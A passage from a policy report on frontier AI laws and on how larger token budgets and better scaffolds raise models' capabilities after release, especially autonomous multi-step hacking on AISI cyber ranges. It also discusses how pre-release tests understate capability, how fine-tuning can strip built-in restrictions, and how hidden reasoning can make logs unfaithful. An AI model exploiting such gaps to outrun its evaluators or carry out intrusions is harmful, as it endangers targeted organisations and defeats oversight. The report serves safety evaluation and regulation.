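There is clearer evidence of political pressure. A 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly lists several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a power of the attorney general to issue regulations and excluded models below the compute threshold. New York's original trigger combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs, but late negotiations replaced it with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes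 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law while criticising Congress and the president for failing to pass something similar, Capitol News Illinois reported.

Some of these changes conflict with the post-training argument. If fine-tuning, distillation and inference can make smaller models dangerous, a legislature has more reason to cover models below the threshold. But California excluded them, and New York dropped its clause on distilled models. Politics does not explain every change, though. The revenue test existed before lawmakers raised it as a concession, so their interest in company size came earlier. Counting reinforcement learning towards the threshold is also a sensible response to newer training methods, whatever the drafters' motives were.

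By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Under the Act, it should favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that a developer can apply before it starts training. A developer could not apply a capability test, such as the benchmark threshold Cohere suggested, before training. It could apply a threshold based on research spending, although outsiders might find a private company's accounts no easier to check than its compute.

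## How compute budgets and scaffolds change what one model can do

Under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, a model does not count as a new model when a customer gives it a larger inference budget or puts it in a better scaffold. In 2026 several groups measured how much such changes add to a model's capabilities, mostly by keeping its weights fixed and varying either the number of tokens it could use or the software around it.

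### Larger budgets in hacking tests

Evaluators cap the tokens, steps, time or money that an agent may use on each attempt at a task. Raising the cap did little to improve older models' results, because they lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes.

This changed with the models of late 2025, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. An agent that works this long produces more text than it can process at once, so AISI used software that compacted the agent's history. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from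 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, as they did for o1 on AIME, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

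These budgets are still small. At the 50-million cap, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay this many times over because they need many tasks and several attempts at each, but someone with a single target doesn't have to. The samples showed that the budget matters but were too small to give precise success rates.

AISI found the same pattern in longer attacks. It built two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent must attack in many connected steps, and tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. According to the published summary of AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill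 from the operator.

Newer models also did better at the same budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in the simulated corporate network, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the other range, an industrial control system, even the best models averaged fewer than 1.5 of 7 steps.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate range, "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens. No model that AISI tested has completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so tests capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

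With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six hacking tasks that AISI expected to take an expert at least eight hours, and did so on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### Software, mathematics and medicine

Hacking might be a special case, since an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, therefore extended AISI's tests to other subjects. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold. Each model had five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and any correct one counted.

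AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues also measured the gain beyond the budgets that published evaluations normally use:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the study | Further gain, in points |
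|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small further gains on software tasks are consistent with the 25% gain, because the table starts at the upper end of the usual budget range and most of the 25% comes before that point. An evaluator who uses one of the smaller published budgets would miss much of that gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems and the gain varied widely between models.

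Newer models generally benefited more. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while most later models kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Newer models used fewer tokens per solution on some benchmarks but not on others. However, according to AISI, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

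HealthBench is the clearest case in which extra tokens did not help. All six models reached a plateau within the usual 16,000 tokens. Yet on a pass/fail version of the measure, their best submission scored about 14 points higher than their first. This gain is hard to use outside a test because models often gave a good answer and then a worse one, and a patient would have no scoring guide for choosing between them.

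AISI argues that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. This explanation fits the results, though McFadyen and colleagues note that an unsuitable scaffold or a grader that cannot recognise better answers might also have produced the HealthBench plateau. The plateau is weak evidence about help with biological weapons, which HealthBench did not test.

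### How long the gains continue

Some software tests also show little benefit from very large budgets. When METR raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 in one scaffold from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. The hacking results therefore may not apply to all work on computers.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, asked whether an agent with a very large budget does better than one that starts again many times. They ran four commercial agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 problems with no known best solution, such as making a piece of code run faster. They compared each agent's best result at one budget with results at other budgets, then converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

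Independent attempts provide an exact standard of comparison. Suppose one side makes *n* attempts and the other makes *m*, all with the same ability. The best of all *n + m* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first side has it with probability *n/(n + m)*. Its odds of winning are *n* to *m*, and its lead is

*400 × log₁₀(n/m)*

Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. At first, several agents gained faster than this because they learned from their earlier attempts. With the largest budgets, all four still improved, but more slowly than this, so starting afresh would have been a better use of the tokens.

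In one case, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. This gave a rating 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. An evaluator who uses the whole budget in one session can still understate what the model can do. However, a higher rating on this scale may reflect only slightly better solutions, so it does not establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

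### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

The effect of the budget on time horizons is easier to compare with the pace of progress between models. At the frontier in mid-2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the 80% horizon for hacking from roughly 2 hours to 14, according to AISI. The number of doublings is

*log₂(14/2) = log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8*

At AISI's February rate of 4.7 months per doubling, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months. By this measure, a budget 20 times larger improves results about as much as a year of new models.

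But AISI measured the 4.7-month doubling time with the lower limit of 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper. Applying that to the earlier figure gives a doubling time of 4.7/1.6 ≈ 2.9 months, so 2.8 doublings would take about 8 months. This estimate is rough because the 60% covers only models from the past year, while the 4.7-month trend began in late 2024.

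The 13-month figure is the time new models would need to reach a 14-hour horizon with the small budget if the old trend continued. The eight-month figure is roughly how long ago the best models had a 2-hour horizon with the large budget.

The slope depends on the budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A model at today's frontier has a horizon of 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A model released a year earlier would have horizons of about 20 minutes and 50 minutes at those budgets, as estimated from the trends above rather than measured. The horizon has therefore grown sixfold in a year at the small budget and about seventeenfold at the large one.

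Task length explains part of this. Across AISI's and METR's tasks, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed to finish a task rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore mainly prevents agents from finishing the longest tasks, which only the newest models could have finished without it.

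Ryan Greenblatt had warned against reading such results as a sign that AI progress depends on ever heavier spending. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026), he separates an agent that uses more tokens because the task is bigger from one that uses more tokens for the same amount of human work. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $1,400 for a 14-hour task, while AISI's most expensive attempts at the 50-million-token limit cost less than $60. Even allowing for several failures, the agent would cost far less than a person. Toby Ord replied that the budget at which returns start to fall off can still be rising, even per hour of human work.

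The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect. AISI's longest hacking task in May was 12 hours, so the estimate probably extends the fitted curve beyond the tasks themselves. The Decoder reports that in a separate study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon also rose with its budget, from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million.

### What scaffolds add

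The scaffold studies of 2026 have less consistent results. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of tests, often in more than one scaffold. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for a particular test reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases could reduce cost as much as two years of progress would.

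On a test of scientific programming, a specialised scaffold made every model tested more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files, another scaffold helped some models and made others worse.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after adjusting for price and benchmark. This is limited evidence about scaffolds in general, because most of the comparisons use the same general-purpose scaffold as a baseline. A better baseline would have shrunk the gains, and the specialised scaffolds may work poorly outside their own tests.

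Jason Starace, an independent researcher, published a more controlled comparison in June 2026 and registered its predictions in advance. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, put five models into three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again
- a planner, an actor and a rater that share the work
- a planner that writes a complete plan before the model starts to carry it out

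Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in Anthropic's web tool, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. GPT-5.5 scored only 6 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst.

Two features of the experiment probably inflate the gap for Opus. ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planning. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may add less when the model already plans by itself.

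METR got a different answer in February 2026. Many people had assumed that its time horizons were too low because it used simple scaffolds instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. METR therefore compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions at each step and carries out the best-rated one.

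Neither commercial scaffold gave a significantly longer horizon. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR also thought that small changes to the commercial scaffolds might improve them moderately.

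### Why the scaffold results are compatible

Much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. A poorly suited scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, but results may differ very little between two competent scaffolds. For one set of software problems on the leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues used, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised scaffold and 34% in the general-purpose one. METR, by contrast, compared the commercial products with scaffolds that already worked well.

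The studies also measure different things. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on the same 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, but each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds. Some of the token difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports a similar result for investment-banking work, where the scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

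A difference in token use between scaffolds can become a difference in what a model can do if the token budget is tight. Suppose M solves a task with 50,000 tokens in an efficient scaffold and needs 40 times as many, or 2 million, in an inefficient one. M succeeds only in the efficient scaffold if the limit is 1 million tokens, but a limit of 10 million lets it succeed in both, and the choice of scaffold then seems not to matter. METR gave its agents between 8 and 16 million tokens, which would hide many such differences.

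Scaffolds may matter less for stronger models, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that a full-featured scaffold beat a minimal one on a software benchmark by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), also finds a narrower spread between scaffolds for newer Claude models and no sign that more complex scaffolds work better. But the best models already solve about three quarters of the problems on these benchmarks, which leaves less room for a gap. On GAIA's harder questions, however, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from scaffolding.

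Training makes some models work better in one scaffold than in others. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes Polar, a system that trains a model by reinforcement learning inside an existing scaffold. One model gained 0.6 points from this training in its own developer's scaffold and 22.6 points in Codex, probably because it had already learned to use the first. The training changed the model's weights, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a scaffold alone, but it suggests why a model can do badly in a scaffold it has not been trained to use.

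### Who can obtain the gains

The gains in these studies are not equally available to everyone:

| Source of the gain | Developer | Paying user | Holder of open weights | Foreseeable from a rising curve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tokens per attempt | Yes | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes, at the cost of the computing | Average success often is; a first success on a given task usually is not |
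| More attempts, with a way to check them | Yes | Yes, within the provider's limits | Yes, at the cost of the computing | Yes, if single attempts sometimes succeed |
| A better scaffold | Yes | Yes, if the provider gives direct access to the model | Yes | No |
| Training the model to use a scaffold | Yes | Only if the provider offers fine-tuning | Yes | Not from a curve for unchanged weights |

Paying users can get much of the benefit, because a larger budget takes money but little skill. Their provider can still limit, monitor or suspend them. Developers face no such outside control, and they can also train a model and its scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues suspect joint training helps explain why Claude models did so well in Claude Code, but their data cannot confirm it.

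Anyone with a model's open weights can do almost everything its developer can, if they can pay for it, and nobody can monitor them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. A 100-million-token attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

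A large budget did not make up for everything these models lacked. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A better scaffold might help with the planning problem.

### Which gains were foreseeable

An evaluator can check whether more tokens are likely to help by looking at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

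*g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2*

The result, *g*, is the gain in success rate per tenfold increase in tokens. If M succeeds on 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, *g* is about 10 percentage points. If the trend continues, M will reach roughly 53% with 500 million. In AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving noticeably at the 50-million-token limit. Higher scores with larger budgets should therefore not surprise anyone who has seen the curves, although a plateau can begin just beyond the last measurement.

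The effect of repeated attempts is easier to forecast. If M succeeds at a task 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This calculation doesn't help with a task that M has never solved, because M could fail every one of a few attempts whether its true success rate is 0% or 2%.

A curve based on completed tasks can hide partial progress. For "The Last Ones", the curve for complete attacks stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, while the number of steps completed was already rising. An evaluator who counted steps had some warning, but could not have known what budget would be enough for a complete attack. AISI is still developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

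Scaffolds cannot be ordered on a numerical scale as token counts can, so there is no trend from which to extrapolate their effects. Starace had predicted that the more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, but the results contradicted this on the harder questions. Starace had also predicted that planning first would help most with tasks involving files, which the results did not support.

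## Whether later capability gains strengthen or weaken the case for testing before release

The difficulty of foreseeing such gains leads people to opposite conclusions about laws that require a test before release.

Some conclude that testing matters more than ever. This is the hidden-ability argument:

1. A new model can have dangerous abilities that appear only with good tools and large budgets.
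2. Testers who use such tools and budgets can find some of these abilities before release.
3. Release is hard to undo.
4. Therefore the more ability a model hides, the more a thorough test before release is worth.

Others conclude that such a test can mislead. This is the false-assurance argument:

1. A test measures one combination of weights, tools and budget on one date.
2. After release, users change the tools and the budget, and the developer may change the weights.
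3. Officials and customers treat a pass as a verdict on the model and relax other precautions.
4. Therefore the more a model can gain after release, the more harm a pass can do.

Both arguments can be right about different tests. Suppose that within a year, 10 of 100 new models turn out to be able to break into company networks. A weak test catches 3 of them, so 7 of the 97 models that pass are dangerous, which lowers the risk only from 10% to 7.2%. A strong test catches 8, so 2 of the 92 that pass are dangerous, or 2.2%. If a pass leads developers to stop watching how customers use their models, the weak test could easily do more harm than good.

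The disagreement is about how much a test can show, and in particular whether good elicitation can set an upper limit on later gains. Suppose testers measure a time horizon of *h* for a model, and *G* is the largest factor by which anyone could raise it before the next test. A pass is reliable if *h × G* is below the dangerous level.

Elicitation helps because it moves gains out of *G*, which testers have to guess, and into *h*, which they can measure. In AISI's hacking tests, testers who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would need a *G* of at least 7 just to allow for a budget of 50 million tokens. If they test at 50 million, *G* only has to cover better scaffolds, further training and still larger budgets.

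### When testers can limit the unknown part

Gains from larger budgets are the easiest to put an upper bound on, provided success rates have stopped rising as the budget grows. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped "Model E" on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, even though the model had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that agents succeeded more often on Cybench with larger budgets but showed no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

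However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that caps on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can also produce a plateau. Using the same set-up for every model makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't prove that any model performed as well as it could. A plateau therefore indicates the limit of what extra tokens can add in one scaffold, and a different scaffold may have a different plateau.

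AISI treats a model's score as a lower bound if it is still rising with the token budget. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. It also reports how reliably a model succeeds at each budget, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown, who worked on o1, similarly proposes that companies' safety frameworks take account of realistic use with a lot of compute.

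AISI's partner Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this figure starts high, because few short runs succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack costs, but less suitable for ruling out an ability, because a rare success may come only in much longer runs.

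AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist for the parts of elicitation other than budgets. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and guard against leaks between the tuning data and the scoring data. They fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

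Under the protocol, testers should consider which kind of attacker they are testing for, since attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. *G* is smaller for a lone amateur than for a well-funded team. AISI also hopes that the best results elicited from today's models can indicate what future models will do, but describes this as promising, not established.

Evaluators also need to set their methods before they see the results. A company that picks the budget and scoring rule afterwards can often find a combination under which its model passes. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering evaluations in advance and reporting them consistently. Two of its authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which may one day have to judge such results.

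Gains from retraining a hosted model don't need to be forecast, because only the developer can retrain it and a law can require a new test before customers get the retrained version. The developer can also cap budgets, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. For a hosted model, *G* therefore has to cover only the period until the next test.

### When they cannot

If M's weights are published, *G* would have to cover everything that anyone does with M for as long as copies exist. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly addresses this by suggesting that testers fine-tune a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights. But testers can use only the methods they know. Someone testing GPT-4 at the start of 2024 could not have applied the reasoning training that OpenAI announced that September.

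Falling prices are easier to plan for. They don't change the token curve, but they let more people afford its expensive end. If prices fall tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a test meant to stay valid for a year needs about ten times the budget an attacker can afford today, and one meant to stay valid for three years needs about a thousand times. Part of that fall probably comes from newer models, so the multiple may be smaller for M's own weights.

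### Four designs and one history

Legislators could require one test at a fixed budget, tests at several budgets with a safety margin, renewed tests, or continuing duties on the developer. To compare them, suppose that M is a hosted model and that 1 million tokens cost $1 at release. A regulator wants to prevent break-ins from costing less than $100 each, because petty criminals could then attack companies in large numbers. All the figures below are invented:

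| Date | Event | Success rate with 100 million tokens | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | The developer releases M | 4% | $100 | $2,500 |
| June | Another company publishes a better scaffold | 20% | $100 | $500 |
| September | The developer cuts its prices tenfold | 20% | $10 | $50 |
| December | The developer updates M with more reinforcement learning | 50% | $10 | $20 |
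| Next March | Thieves publish the updated weights | 50% or more | about $10 | $20 or less |

M passes a single test in March with 10 million tokens per attempt, because it never manages a break-in with so few. Nothing later triggers another test. Yet a patient criminal could already buy a break-in for about $2,500 in March, and by September the price is below the regulator's limit.

Testing at several token budgets would require many attempts at the 100-million-token budget. If the true success rate is 4%, ten attempts have only a 34% chance of producing at least one success. Fifty attempts have an 87% chance and cost $5,000.

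If the testers do measure the 4%, whether they flag M before release depends on the safety margin. The cost per success has to fall by a factor of 25 to reach the $100 limit, so a margin of 30 would flag M and a margin of 10 would not. The wider margin restricts M for six months before it crosses the limit, and would also restrict other models that never cross it. Even a margin of 30 is smaller than the total fall in cost, since by December break-ins are 125 times cheaper than in March.

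Anthropic's experience suggests that this number is hard to choose. The company admitted in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer in its policy, and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. By version 2.2, in May 2025, the standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was whether a model was "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous level, which leaves the size of the margin to judgement.

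Reversing the burden of proof avoids the need for the number. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This approach is cautious when current tests are inconclusive, but it makes no allowance for scaffolds developed later.

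Now suppose the law requires repeat tests with 100 million tokens, every six months and before any update to the weights. The September test shows a cost of $50, and the December test, run before customers get the update, shows $20. In both cases the developer can still restrict M. But if the developer had cut its prices in October, nobody would have measured the effect until the December update. A law could also make new scaffolds a trigger for testing, but somebody would have to notice them and judge which ones matter.

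Continuing duties would require the developer, for as long as it offers M, to monitor how people use it, keep up with outside scaffolds, limit dangerous use, protect the weights and report important changes. In June it might see customers attacking networks with the new scaffold. In September it would know about the price cut before anyone else and could exclude long hacking runs by unknown customers. Protecting the weights would also make the theft less likely, which a test cannot do. But the developer would still need test results to know which kinds of use are dangerous.

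The controls that such duties need largely exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that 15 have at least a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, although controls on its hosting platform may survive. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, but a second rater gave the same score to five of the seven mechanisms they checked.

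In short form, the four designs compare as follows:

| Event | One test at a fixed budget | Several budgets with a margin | Renewed tests | Continuing duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Misses the 4% success rate | Finds it, given enough attempts | Depends on the first test's budget | Need a test to guide them |
| New scaffold | Misses it | Covers it if the margin is wide enough | Catch it at the next test | Catch it if the developer notices |
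| Price cut | Misses it | Covers it with a margin of at least 25 | Catch it at the next test | Developer knows in advance |
| Training update | Misses it | Not fully covered, even by a margin of 30 | Catch it before customers get it | Catch it if the developer must assess updates |
| Leak | Misses it | Can justify better security beforehand | Can measure the danger but not undo it | Make it less likely; little control afterwards |

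For a hosted model, repeated testing and continuing duties address most of what happened with M, and the developer can learn what to watch for from a first test at large budgets. But if the developer intends to publish the weights, the test before release matters more than anything done afterward, so the margin should be much wider.

### Declared budgets and reasoning logs

Some of these ideas are specific enough to write into a code of practice. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, proposes three additions to the technical annexes of the EU's Code:

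- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for each call to the model. Auditors could check this against signed technical specifications and logs.
- Providers would run dangerous-capability tests at that largest budget.
- Providers would log a model's full reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request. They would also disclose any reasoning that takes place outside the visible text, and any training that rewards individual reasoning steps, since both can make the logs less faithful.

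None of this needs a research breakthrough, as the poster points out. The most useful feature of a declared limit may be that raising it is a visible event. Once the provider raises the limit, the old test no longer covers what customers can do, and the provider has to run a new one.

However, a per-call limit does little to constrain an agent because, according to the poster itself, one task can involve hundreds of calls. If M's provider declared a limit of 100,000 tokens per call, a customer could use 100 million tokens on one attack by making 1,000 calls. The declaration and the test would need to cover the total tokens used for a task, but a limit on that total is harder to enforce because a customer can split a task between accounts.

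Caparelli Piochi acknowledges several other limits. Budget declarations work only where the provider controls the servers, so open-weight models would need a disclosure in their documentation instead. The proposals do not cover small models distilled from larger ones. Logs are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that. The reforms are written for the EU, though the British and American testing institutes could adopt them.

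### When companies test again

In its abstract, *The Inference Gap* criticises the AI Act and company safety policies for assuming that training largely determines capability. This criticism is only partly fair to current company policies. OpenAI asks its testers to use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". But company policies vary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that twelve companies' policies cover accountability, nine cover how often to evaluate models and seven cover elicitation.

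OpenAI's 2025 framework requires an assessment of every new frontier model the company plans to release, and of agents that substantially advance the frontier. An existing model needs a new assessment if OpenAI significantly changes how it offers the model, such as by allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights, and the old reports no longer apply as a result. Updates and distilled models need one if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. Otherwise, a version derived from a model below the "High" level ordinarily needs no extra safeguards.

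This exemption is somewhat circular, because the company may need a test to discover that a capability has risen unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU law, reduces the problem with lighter tests when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk has changed. Every six months, OpenAI also considers whether to update its report on its most capable models covered by the AI Act. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU Code.

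Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, according to the summary *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. In the April 2026 version of the framework, Google DeepMind also aims to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life.

Anthropic has moved furthest from testing tied to releases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a risk report on all its public models every three to six months, rather than one for each release. The company must also do a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The reports must include evidence about each model's capabilities, but the policy sets no expiry date for old test results.

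M's December update would probably trigger a new assessment at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The June scaffold and the September price cut are less certain to trigger one, because M's weights stay the same and the listed examples mostly concern changes the developer makes. Anthropic's policy would not clearly cover M's hacking, since its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

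A new assessment also matters less if no one has to act on the result. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. They value the openness of its new reports, including about internal models, but note that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. A law could set the consequences of a bad result, which a voluntary policy leaves to the company.

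### Cost, delay and endless retesting

Computing cost is a weak objection to large token budgets in most hacking tests. Even at AISI's maximum of $60 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $60,000, or 0.3% of a $20 million pretraining run. Testers can also use one long run to estimate results at smaller budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* did this by applying lower limits to completed runs, although an agent that knew it had fewer tokens might have worked differently.

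Other costs are harder to dismiss. AISI mentions a software test on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens. Laboratory studies of biological risk need specialists and equipment, and good elicitation needs skilled staff whom small companies may not have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed for continuous monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute that the company monitors in its research, which would add a lot to long agent runs.

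The delay caused by testing is a real drawback because models now come out so often. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by experts, for cases that need more evidence. A developer can also start testing a near-final version and repeat the important tests on the final one, as OpenAI did with o1.

Testing at short intervals catches capability changes sooner only if each test is good enough to find them, and hurrying can make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's review also found that some tests had omitted basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers.

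Not every model needs endless retesting. Developers do not need to retest a model for a dangerous ability it has already shown, or retest a model they have withdrawn and kept secure. They can also cover a whole category of similar models with one analysis, as Anthropic suggests. Models with published weights remain candidates for retesting indefinitely, but new tests cannot undo their release. A public institute could occasionally test the most capable of these, mainly to tell hospitals, companies and other likely targets what attackers can now do.

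## The return of government review before release in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking skills. The company decided not to offer it to the public and warned likely hacking targets about it before release. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had scrapped his predecessor's reporting rules for frontier models, ordered federal agencies to set up a way to examine such models before release.

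### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to 11 large partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Anthropic wanted as many flaws as possible fixed before other people had a similar model.

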